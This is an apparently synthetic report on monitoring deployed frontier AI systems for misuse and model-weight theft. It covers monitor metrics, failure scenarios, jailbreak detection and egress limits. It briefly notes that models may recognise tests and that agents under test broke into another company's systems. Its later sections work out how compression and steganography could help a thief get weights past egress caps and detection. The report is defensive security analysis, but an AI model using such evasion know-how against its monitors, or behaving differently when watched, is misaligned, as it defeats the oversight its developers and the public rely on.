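# Scenario-based monitoring of deployed frontier AI systems for misuse and exfiltration

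## Frontier AI in use, and what monitoring it means

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, together with the software around them. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build these models and mostly don't release copies. Customers send requests over the internet to machines that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can see much of what people do with a model and notice if someone is trying to steal it. Monitoring a deployed system means deliberately using this access to look for problems. In this report, a monitor is any process, automated or human, that examines activity for signs of a failure and can raise an alarm.

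Developers' published safety policies generally address both theft and misuse of their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve company policies published by December 2025. METR is an organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. All twelve policies include measures against misuse of a model in service, and eleven include measures against theft of the model. These policies are commitments, and someone still has to detect when they fail.

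### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company writes a tool that uses a model to summarise contracts. The tool reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. Each request contains a prompt, which is the text the model responds to, and a key that identifies the company's account.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes what happens next at one developer. An API server turns the prompt into tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes. It also handles most of the other request logic. The prompt then goes to an inference server, where specialised chips run the model and generate the answer token by token. The answer returns to the customer through the API server.

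Only the inference server receives the model weights, the numbers learned in training, so customers can use a model without ever having access to them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. A thief has to gain access to the machines, the storage or the staff to steal them, so theft and misuse tend to leave traces in different places.

The developer can observe different data at each stage of a request. Account data shows who registered, what checks they passed, where they connect from and how often they send requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, mentions unexpected locations and suspicious patterns of API calls as things a monitor might detect. At the API server, the developer can read prompts, outputs and earlier turns of the conversation, as well as any data a customer uploads for fine-tuning, which is further training of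 the model on the customer's own examples. At the inference server, monitors can examine the model's activations, which are the intermediate values of its calculation, and the chain of thought, which is reasoning that many models write out in text before the answer.

The picture widens when the model works as an agent, meaning a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little human direction between steps. An agent might run code, open web pages or edit files. Each of these takes a tool call, a request from the model to some other piece of software, and each call is one more thing to examine. (If the tool runs on the customer's own computer, the developer may see the call and the result that comes back, and little of what happened in between.)

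Monitoring also uses server and network records, which are separate from what anyone asked the model. Server logs show who signed in to which machine and what they did there. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Each of these requests can be logged. Network traffic records show how much data leaves the machines and where it goes. Because a large model's weights make a very large file, the volume of data alone can reveal a theft.

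The parties that handle a request to a hosted model do not all see the same data. *Security Model*, a document from the AI developer Cohere, lists several such parties, from the company that supplies the computers to the one that operates the service. Without special protection, the supplier of the computers can read anything in their memory. Cohere offers a version of its service meant to stop all of these parties, including Cohere, from reading a customer's prompts and answers while the model runs. Anthropic has sketched a design in which text stays encrypted except on the API server and inside a small trusted program that feeds the chips. Such designs improve privacy, and Anthropic's also protects the model's weights, but they restrict monitors to the places where prompts are unencrypted. As a way around this restriction, Anthropic has suggested that the trusted program could refuse to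 run the model unless a safety check has approved the request. It described the work as early and promised no product.

### What can go wrong, and where

A person or group misuses an AI system by using it to cause harm or to break the terms of access. Misuse often begins with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards. It reasons that getting serious help with a weapon takes many exchanges over a long period, so a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use to an attacker. The many exchanges also give the defender more than one chance to notice the misuse.

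Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The Frontier Model Forum lists distillation among possible safety methods, since a developer could use it to make a specialised model that lacks dangerous knowledge. It becomes misuse when a customer copies a model in breach of the provider's terms, which the customer does through ordinary requests.

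Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of model weights out of the developer's control. Unlike someone misusing a hosted model, a thief with the weights can run the model on other machines, where, as Anthropic points out, the developer's monitoring and safeguards no longer apply.

The system may also do something nobody authorised, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorised action by GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, as a separate route to serious harm, and says this risk applies to internal development as well as to service for customers.

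*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. By that standard, a model that writes code for its own developer is deployed, even if no customer can use it. Internal use may even be more sensitive than external use. Developers give agents work in safety research and model training, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes, and an agent trying to do damage could exploit the access this work gives it.

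Incidents during tests count here only as evidence about detection, because they are not failures of deployed systems in the sense above. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the attack. That may well be right, but the claim rests on tests that OpenAI ran on its own safeguards after the event.

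### How monitoring differs from the other safeguards

Developers also test models before release, train them to refuse harmful requests and restrict who may use them. Good results from one of these safety measures do not show that another works.

Testing before release measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave in controlled settings. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why this is not enough. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, real users do things that testers did not think of, and some models have shown signs of recognising a test, so they may behave differently outside one. Monitoring tracks what happens with real users after release. Rao and colleagues use the term broadly, for any measurement after deployment, and sort it into six categories that range from whether the service stays up to whether it promotes human flourishing. Monitoring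 for misuse and theft falls mostly under the category they call security.

In refusal training, developers change the model itself by showing it examples of requests it should decline or rewarding it for declining them. When this works, no harm follows and no monitor is necessary, but it does not always work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one attempt in twelve for another layer to handle. A jailbroken model will not normally flag the jailbreak, so a separate process has to detect it.

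Access control determines who can use a system and what they may do with it. It overlaps with monitoring more than the other two do, because a decision about access often changes what a monitor does. For example, Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from parts of its automatic blocking so that legitimate scientists can work on sensitive subjects. It still monitors whether these organisations follow its usage policy, and relies more on that monitoring because it blocks less.

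### Blocking at once or finding out later

A real-time monitor examines activity as it happens and can interrupt it. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers that could block a narrow range of material in the model's inputs and outputs, at first only material about biological weapons. If a classifier flags a suspected attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can also steer the answer by adding instructions to the standing text that the model receives. OpenAI built monitors for Astra that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding product Codex, the user may then be asked to review the action before the work continues, but over the API the task stops.

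A real-time monitor has to run on all the traffic it protects and produce a result while the customer waits, so the developer cannot make it very slow or very expensive. Its mistakes also affect innocent users. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

An offline monitor reviews stored records of past activity. Because no user is waiting for a response, it can use a larger model, take more time, and search for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers offline than in real time to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. For agents inside AI companies, GovAI describes a routine in which one AI model reviews transcripts of another's actions and flags anything suspicious, and human reviewers then assess the flagged cases and decide what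 to do. The agent has already acted by the time this review takes place. Privacy and retention promises to customers also limit what the developer stores, and therefore what an offline monitor can review.

The two kinds work best together, and not only because one may catch what the other missed. Anthropic uses its offline monitoring to estimate how often something harmful gets past the real-time classifiers and how often those classifiers flag harmless traffic. In effect the slow monitor marks the fast one's work. (It is still an imperfect marker, since a jailbreak that fools both will show up in neither count.)

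The value of a late alarm depends on the failure. An alarm the morning after someone steals a model's weights may help an investigation, but it will not get the weights back. If someone is using a model over several months to develop a weapon, an alarm after a week could still matter a great deal.

### Counting hits and misses

Four quantities describe how well a monitor performs. The following example illustrates them with invented numbers. A developer handles 100,000 conversations in one day. Its misuse monitor can examine 90,000 of them, and the other 10,000 belong to customers whose contracts forbid such examination.

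| Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 899 | 89,001 | 89,900 |
| All examined | 969 | 89,031 | 90,000 |
| Not examined | – | – | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, which is 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags, which is 899 out of 89,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real failures, which is 70 out of 969, or about 7%. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that the monitor can examine, which is 90%.

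People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, as the Frontier Model Forum does when it describes precision as avoiding false positives. The monitor in the example wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false because harmless conversations far outnumber the rest. Reviewers will care about the monitor's precision of 7%, while ordinary customers will care about its false-positive rate of 1%.

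The 70% recall holds only for the conversations that the monitor examined. If the 10,000 others contain 40 more cases of misuse, the developer catches 70 cases out of 140, or half. The share could easily be lower, since people who want to hide misuse have good reason to look for the part of the service that the monitor doesn't cover.

A statement about monitoring coverage should specify what is covered. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitors for unauthorised behaviour run on all outside customers' use of Astra in which the model has tools. It also reports that monitoring inside the company covers the full record of what the model does, including its chains of thought. The first claim leaves open whether conversations without tools are monitored. Neither claim establishes recall, the share of targeted behaviour that the monitors detect, because a monitor can examine everything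 and still miss most of that behaviour.

In practice, the developer can fill in only part of the table. It sees 969 alarms and learns from review that 70 were real. It does not know that the monitor missed another 30 cases among the 89,031 conversations that raised no alarm, and it can only guess how many more are in the unexamined traffic. On a day with no alarms, its records might look the same whether nothing had happened or the monitor had missed everything.

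Anyone who runs or relies on a monitor needs to know which harms it should look for, because no monitor can look for every kind at once. They also need to decide how closely to monitor, since closer monitoring uses more computing and reviewer time and interrupts more work. The hardest question is what they can conclude when the monitor flags nothing.

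## What a failure scenario is and how monitoring follows from it

A failure scenario is a written account of how one specific harm would come about. It names an actor and their resources, a target, the steps the actor takes, how long those steps take, and the resulting harm. A developer has to write this account first because misuse in general leaves no particular trace, which makes it hard to build a monitor for it.

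The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives a similar list for cyberattacks: the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. The list should also include timing, because an alarm is only useful if it comes early enough for someone to act.

This invented scenario is set at the insurance company whose programmer built a tool to summarise contracts. An employee publishes code and forgets to remove the company's API key. On Monday, a fraudster who has a mail server and a list of the insurer's customers finds the key. The fraudster sends a few requests to check that it works, then spends two days using the model to write emails that appear to come from the insurer and demand an overdue payment. The fraudster sends the emails on Thursday, and some customers pay.

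Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Hazards, thresholds and policy categories

Safety documents also list hazards, capability thresholds and categories of forbidden use, but none of these specifies what a developer should look for in the records.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as a state of a system that will lead to losses if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. One of its examples is a company whose safeguards do not match the actual abilities of the model it has deployed. This mismatch can exist without anyone doing anything, and it could last for a year without causing harm.

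A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The threshold in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model can cross this threshold before anyone has misused it. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several of its models as able to give such help with known chemical and biological weapons. An alarm tied to the threshold would therefore stay on whether or not anyone was misusing those models.

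Usage policies list categories of forbidden use, such as cyberattacks in Anthropic's policy. These categories help a reviewer label a conversation, but "cyberattacks" covers both a teenager breaking into a school's computers and a state agency spying on an embassy, and the two would leave very different traces.

In a failure scenario about weapons, a person with a basic science education might get past a model's refusals, ask it dozens of times over three months for help with a known pathogen, and release the pathogen in a city.

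### From the steps to an alarm

The developer lists the steps and asks what each one leaves behind. For the fraudster, the list might look like this:

| Step | What the developer could observe | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the key | Nothing on its own servers | – |
| Tests the key | Requests from a new location | Common |
| Has the model write the emails | A burst of near-identical payment demands | Rare |
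| Sends the emails | Nothing | – |

A trace is a useful indicator if the scenario would produce it and ordinary use rarely would. One way to measure this is to divide recall by the false-positive rate. In the earlier example the ratio is 70, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a conversation is misuse by 70, from 1:899 to 70:899.

The developer then has to set the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the developer has 200,000 customer accounts. On any day, one innocent account in 100 sends requests from a new location, and one in 200 produces an unusual burst of similar text. An alarm on location alone would go off 2,000 times a day. If the alarm requires both signs, and the two are independent, it goes off about 10 times a day, which a small team could review. They are probably not quite independent, since a company that moves its software to a new cloud provider and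 then runs a big job will show both. The stricter threshold also delays the alarm, which can't go off until the burst occurs.

The developer then has to decide what to do when the alarm goes off. Suppose the monitor runs every night. The burst starts on Monday afternoon, the alarm goes off early on Tuesday, and a reviewer suspends the key by noon. That is almost two days before the emails go out, but it doesn't stop them because the fraudster has already saved a first batch and can send it without the model. If the developer also calls the insurer, the insurer can warn its customers before Thursday.

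Let *d* be the delay between the first usable trace and the alarm, and *r* the time from the alarm to an effective response. Let *s* be the time from that same trace to the last moment at which the response would still prevent the harm. Monitoring can prevent the harm only if *d* + *r* < *s*. The value of *s* depends on how fast the attacker works and which response the developer chooses. If the response is to suspend the key, *s* is only as long as it takes to write the first batch of emails. If the response is to warn the customers, *s* is more than two days.

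In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A nightly monitor would be too slow to be useful against such an attack. Carlucci and colleagues raise the same worry about AI agents working inside AI companies, comparing a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed at which agents act.

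Some scenarios leave no trace the developer can monitor, or leave one only after the harm, so adjusting thresholds or hiring more reviewers won't help. The clearest case is a model with published weights, because anyone can run it out of the developer's sight. Meta, which publishes the weights of some of its models, addresses this in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. When Meta may publish a model, it tests how the model holds up against attackers who can train it further. If the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta commits to releasing it only once safeguards have reduced the risk. When a scenario has no indicator, the developer can only prevent it, by withholding the model, removing the dangerous ability or making one of the steps impossible.

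### Anthropic's scenario for weapons guidance

Anthropic's 2025 report applies this kind of reasoning to a much more serious harm, in which a person or group without expert knowledge tries to build and use a weapon capable of mass casualties. Anthropic expects the process to take weeks to months and a non-expert to need substantial help, in the form of dozens of queries. It reached this view by consulting Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, and through a Frontier Model Forum expert workshop. This is expert judgement about something nobody has yet observed, and Anthropic keeps the details of the scenario internal.

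Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because of the number of queries involved. It calls such a jailbreak highly effective if the model's answers also remain accurate and detailed, and says both properties come in degrees. The sign to watch for is therefore repeated use of a general jailbreak over a long period.

Because a jailbreak has to exist before anyone can use it, the developer can also search for the jailbreak itself. Anthropic pays outside companies to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen API keys, and it pays researchers who report jailbreaks to it. Neither practice requires reading customers' conversations.

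When Anthropic finds a jailbreak, it can retrain the classifiers that block dangerous requests. In its tests, making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expects the whole fix to take 1 to 10 days in many cases. If an attacker needs months, that leaves a comfortable margin. But a jailbreak that exposes a fundamental weakness could take weeks to months to fix, and the margin may then disappear unless Anthropic takes more drastic measures in the meantime.

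Anthropic predicted that, with these measures, a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that would give an attacker 6 to 12 days of access. That might be enough for a few dozen queries if the attacker saves up questions for the days when a jailbreak works. The limited access would hinder the attacker more if each answer raises laboratory problems that the attacker has to solve before knowing what to ask next. Anthropic describes the help as sustained and iterative, which suggests that it has something like this in mind.

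The report describes seven variants of the scenario, and the useful indicators differ between them. If an attacker uses a public jailbreak, Anthropic can find it on the forums where it was shared. If the attacker discovers a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the evidence is in the attacker's own traffic. An attacker might also exploit a customer's exemption from the classifiers, perhaps with a stolen key, in which case the account's behaviour matters most. In the variants where someone steals the model weights, monitoring prompts doesn't help, and the developer has to monitor its servers and network. Anthropic considers these alternatives less likely than the use of a public jailbreak.

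In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had put less emphasis on its offline search for jailbreaks because it had not found the search "actionable enough to prioritize". That is a reasonable ground for dropping a monitor, since an alarm prevents nothing if no one acts on it. But offline review was one of the few ways to catch an attacker with a private jailbreak, because a working jailbreak has by definition got past the real-time classifiers.

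The other development revealed a gap in the list of actors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts a later risk report's disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the model's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. The seven published variants cover customers, users with exemptions and thieves, but not these contractors. A developer could avoid this kind of gap by starting the scenario from a list of everyone who can reach the model.

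### What Anthropic left out, and why

Anthropic provisionally excluded threats that do not involve sustained interaction with the model over weeks or months. It reasoned that someone with months to spend on a project is far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from one short exchange. It acknowledged that a non-expert might get a useful plan in a short session and carry it out without further help, and said it could not confidently judge how likely this is. It also accepted less protection against the routes to a weapon it had not focused on, which it judged less likely to matter.

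This exclusion matters because someone who leaves with a complete plan is in the same position as the fraudster with saved emails. The remaining steps may take months, but none requires the model, so blocking the account achieves little. Monitoring would have to catch the person during the session or give the authorities enough information to find them afterwards.

In an Anthropic experiment, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with the model scored 63%, but every participant made errors that Anthropic classed as critical failures. In 2025, then, a short period of access helped a good deal with planning but was not enough to produce a plan without critical failures. This supports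 the exclusion for the model tested, but less so for later models, which may make fewer of those errors.

Anthropic says it would reconsider the scenario if its estimates changed, such as how long an attacker needs access or how many potential attackers there are. It has since revised parts of the scenario. The February 2026 report narrowed the focus to chemical and biological weapons because, in Anthropic's view, radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on obtaining materials than on knowledge. It gave priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, partly because they would give less warning. A chemical attack on a comparable scale would probably take many smaller attacks, Anthropic argued, which would give others a chance to notice before the total became catastrophic.

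The company policy based on these scenarios also keeps changing. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the scenario it was worried about. The newest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

When monitoring is derived from a failure scenario, it is still unsettled how severe a jailbreak must be before it should trigger an alarm. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor bad behaviour, while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs. Anthropic has proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks and notes that developers and governments have not agreed on one.

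### How Meta works back from the outcome

Version 2 of Meta's framework, which Meta announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, starts with catastrophic outcomes. Meta then works out the pathways that could lead to each outcome, which it calls threat scenarios, identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute, and designs tests for those abilities. Meta justifies this order by arguing that the outcomes worth preventing change more slowly than the models do.

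An outcome must meet four criteria to be included. Someone must be able to describe a causal path to it that Meta can simulate. The harm must be devastating and large in scale. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. Its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A late alarm is least useful for outcomes that meet this last criterion, so any useful monitoring indicator has to come from the steps before the outcome.

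One of the outcomes is large-scale financial loss through fraud. Its scenario is an operation that uses AI to automate choosing victims, writing messages, creating false identities, slowly building trust and moving money, at much lower cost than would otherwise be possible. Meta lists several abilities that would enable this, including creating and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help.

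A monitor is fairly easy to derive from this scenario. The company that runs the model could see the messages being written, a bank could see the money move, and a social network could see the accounts appear. Meta runs both models and social networks, so it could observe more of this scenario than a developer that only sells access through an API.

Meta's published scenarios stop short of this. Meta mainly uses them to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards, although it also commits to monitoring for malicious cyber use. It withholds the detailed steps while it works out how to balance openness against security. That is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether Meta's monitors match its scenarios. They can't check this for Anthropic either.

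The wording of a scenario can also change how capable a model must be to meet it. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recorded an earlier version of Meta's first cyber outcome, which concerned break-ins at large companies protected by best practice, such as fully updated software. The corresponding scenario in version 2 covers attacks that AI makes much cheaper or faster against targets whose security is typical of their kind. A model could meet the new description without being able to defeat the best defences. Meta also acknowledges that it cannot have anticipated every scenario.

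### Putting probabilities on the steps

A quantitative risk model takes the list of steps and gives each one a probability. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this works and mention that the research organisation SaferAI has applied it to cyber misuse. If *p*₁ is the chance that the attacker completes the first step, *p*₂ the chance of completing the second given the first, and so on, then the chance that an attempt succeeds is

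*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose an attack has four steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Their product is 0.012, so about one attempt in 80 succeeds. A monitor that catches 70% of attackers at the second step, early enough to stop them, lowers the chance of success to 0.0036, or about one in 280. With 100 attempts a year, the expected number of successes falls from 1.2 to 0.36. Developers can use this calculation to compare a monitor at one step with a stronger barrier at another.

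Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the four probabilities could be as low as half or as high as double its estimate, the result could be anywhere from 0.075% to 19%. The simple product also leaves out the possibility that an attacker who fails at a step may learn from it and try again.

For cyberattacks, the numbers have some basis. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives a standard way to divide an attack into steps, and security researchers have decades of data on real attacks. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the method fails for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably restrain or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. Nobody has an established way to divide such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are too immature to supply the numbers. In 2025, Anthropic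 similarly judged that confident figures were not feasible for weapons guidance, and chose instead to identify the most likely paths and put significant obstacles in them.

The list of steps may be more useful than the final probability for designing a monitor, because a developer can ask what evidence each step leaves without knowing whether the step's chance of success is 10% or 40%.

### When only the purpose differs

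Suppose two scientists each ask a model to help write a grant application for research on how a virus spreads, which could contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. They make the same requests in the same order over the same few weeks, but one wants the vaccine and the other the weapon. The worry is realistic, since biological misuse is one of the seven areas in which Anthropic reported disrupting activity in September 2026.

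By the definition, the second scientist's story is a failure scenario because it has an actor, a target, steps, a duration and a harm. The first scientist's story isn't one because it doesn't end in harm. But the derivation fails at the choice of indicators, because whatever appears in one scientist's requests also appears in the other's. Recall therefore equals the false-positive rate. If one such application in 10,000 has a bad purpose, then on average one alarm in 10,000 will be real, whatever the threshold.

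The developer can look for differences outside the text. When Anthropic considers exempting a customer from its classifiers, it checks whether the organisation is legitimate and follows the usage policy, and how well it protects its information. By February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 such exemptions. Checks like these would expose someone who pretends to work at a laboratory, but not a real employee with a bad purpose. The two projects may also diverge later, in what the scientists order or how they respond to a safety review, but a supplier or a university would see that before the AI developer did.

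The alternative is to restrict the subject for everyone who hasn't passed the checks. Anthropic has moved in this direction. According to the broadcaster KEYT, the company says its recent models, including Claude Fable 5, restrict access to "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries". Restricting the subject would stop an unvetted attacker whatever their purpose, but it would also obstruct many honest researchers for each attacker it stops.

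Anthropic's 2025 report describes a similar variant, in which an attacker learns what they need by asking about subjects that seem harmless. The company considered it unlikely to succeed because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts. That may be true when the questions together point towards a weapon. But with the two grant applications, a classifier that reads only the requests has to block both scientists or neither.

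## Detecting the theft of model weights

Someone stealing model weights is easier to detect than the scientist with a bad purpose, because the thief has to move a very large file, while customers mostly receive small ones.

The weights of a frontier model take up roughly one terabyte, and sometimes several. A typical answer is about two kilobytes, so a terabyte is equivalent to about 500 million answers. If the insurance company's tool received 1,000 contract summaries a day, it would take almost 1,400 years to receive a terabyte.

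By a rough outside estimate, a leading developer's models send all customers combined about a terabyte of text a day, which is about the size of the model weights. The developer has to let this text through while preventing anyone from sending the weights out with it.

### Capping outbound data

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a set of machines in a given time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) credits a 2024 proposal with the idea of setting this cap for language models as low as customer demand allows. The cap is simple to enforce because the device enforcing it only has to count bytes, not recognise weights. If the device is separate from the servers that run the model, it keeps working even when an attacker controls all of them.

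When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems. The company had more than 100 security controls by then, many of them standard practice elsewhere, and singled this one out as more specific to protecting model weights. Anthropic can also block outbound traffic that looks unusual. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even after breaking into much of its network. To set the limits, staff first had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why, which the company counted as a side benefit.

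The announcement gave no figures for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long they would delay a theft. Anthropic also designed these protections against attackers other than governments, but government hackers may be the most likely to attempt a slow theft.

If outgoing data were capped at the average daily traffic, stealing the weights would take about a day. The thief would have to use the whole connection to finish that quickly, and every customer would notice that the service had stopped. But a developer has to set the cap above average demand because traffic rises and falls. Suppose customers receive 1 terabyte on an average day and the cap is 1.5 terabytes. A thief could use the spare half-terabyte each day to copy 1 terabyte of weights in two days without displacing any customer traffic.

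How well a cap on outgoing data works depends on the service. Prompts and hidden reasoning don't have to leave the machines, so the cap can be lower. Images, audio and video do, and they are much larger than text, so a service that generates them needs a higher cap. The method works best for large models with few users and worst for small, popular models, whose daily text output may be many times the size of their weights.

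### How long a theft takes

Let *M* be the size of the weights, *k* the factor by which the thief can compress them, *D* the amount of data that leaves each day, and *u* the share of *D* that the thief can use. The theft then takes

*T* = *M* / (*k* × *D* × *u*)

days. If the developer has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft on each day, the thief stays undetected for the whole time with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues use this model, except that they split *D* into the number of accounts the thief controls and the data each one receives.

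The figures in the following table are calculated, not measured. They assume 1 terabyte of weights, 1 terabyte of output a day and a 5% daily chance of detection. The 0.5% in two of the rows is the share of output that a thief might still be able to use to smuggle out weights under a technique called inference verification.

| Share of output the thief can use | Compression of the weights | Days to steal them | Chance of staying undetected |
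|---|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | None | 1 | 95% |
| 0.5% | None | 200 | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 16-fold | 12.5 | 53% |

Compressing the weights shortens the theft only 16-fold, but it raises the chance of escaping detection from almost zero to slightly above 50%, because that chance falls exponentially with the time the theft takes.

The 16-fold figure comes from an experiment in which Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small openly published model. After they restored it, its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was only 1.6% lower. Compression for ordinary use doesn't go nearly this far, because a company serving customers needs a model that runs efficiently in its compressed form, while a thief can spend a lot of time and money restoring the model.

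The factor of 16 will not necessarily hold for frontier models. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for the much larger Llama-3-70B. They base this on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than showing that the restored model works. But developers often serve models at half or a quarter of their original size, so the terabyte in the example may already be compressed. If it is at a quarter of its original size, a thief who can compress the original to a sixteenth gains only another factor of four. The theft would then take 50 days, and the chance of staying undetected would be about 8%.

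The table also assumes that the thief can collect every answer the service sends out. In the scenario Brown and colleagues consider, the thief receives data only through accounts that he or she has created or taken over. If those accounts receive 1% of the output, every theft in the table takes 100 times as long, so the 12.5-day theft would take almost three and a half years.

The weakest part of the model is *p*. Nobody has measured it, and it probably isn't constant, because a thief who moves faster is easier to notice. More seriously, a monitor that fails on the first day may fail on every later day for the same reason, in which case extra time doesn't help the developer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitor can't detect the thief's technique at all, and a 50% chance that it has a 10% probability of detecting it each day. The average probability of detection on the first day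 is still 5%, but the chance of getting through 200 days undetected is about 50%, compared with 0.004% if *p* were a constant 5%.

The theft time sets *s*, the time available for an alarm and a response, as defined for the insurance fraud. A theft that takes minutes or hours will usually be over before anyone can act, so the developer has to prevent it. If it takes days, a good monitor and a quick security team have a chance to stop it partway, which helps if, as Brown and colleagues assume, part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If the thief must take years to avoid an alarm, the model may be out of date before the theft is complete. Egress limits can lengthen a theft from hours to days, but lengthening it to years takes a monitor that forces the thief to slow down.

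### Compressing the honest traffic

The developer can use compression too. If the protected machines compress answers before sending them out and another computer expands them outside, serving the same customers takes less bandwidth, so the developer can lower the cap.

Text compresses well. The common program gzip shrinks Wikipedia articles to about a third of their size. Language models can help shrink them to about a tenth, because the models predict the next token and predictable text takes few bits to record. The openly published model Mistral-7B helped compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Small add-ons trained for particular subjects brought this down to 9%, or 10% when the system had to choose the add-on from the prompt alone.

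These methods preserve every word. If the customer needs a useful answer but not exact wording, the model can first restate its answer as briefly as possible. On mathematics and programming problems, this reduced the data to about 3%.

A 2026 experiment went much further, reducing what has to leave the protected machines to ten bits per problem. A small model outside attempts the problem, then asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions, each answered with one bit. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the machines inside can run their own copy of the small model and work out what it would ask. With Anthropic's Haiku as the small model and Opus as the large one, the exchange recovered 23% to 72% of the performance gap between them on easier sets of problems and 7% to 38% on harder ones. That is a large gain for ten bits, but no developer could run a service on it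 yet.

Ordinary compression is the more practical option. If it reduces a day's text output from 1 terabyte to 100 gigabytes and the developer lowers the cap to match, stealing 1 terabyte of uncompressed weights takes at least 10 days. A thief who compresses the weights 16-fold needs only 15 hours, so compression can help the thief more than the developer.

Lossless compression also does little about data hidden inside ordinary answers, since it preserves whatever the answers contain. A thief limited to 5 gigabytes of hidden data a day could still send most of it through a 100-gigabyte connection. The tenfold gain from compression and the 200-fold gain from inference verification therefore don't combine into a 2,000-fold gain. Shorter answers reduce both kinds of traffic, because they leave fewer tokens to hide anything in.

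### Replaying the model's answers

Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another that appears innocent. A thief who controls an inference server could use it to send pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. Someone reading the answers might never notice, and a cap on total traffic has to let these answers through.

Inference verification means recomputing a model's responses on trusted machines to check that they are what the model should have produced. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A common way to choose a token is to add a random number to each score and take the token with the highest total. Computers generate these random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed can repeat the calculation and find the token the server should have chosen.

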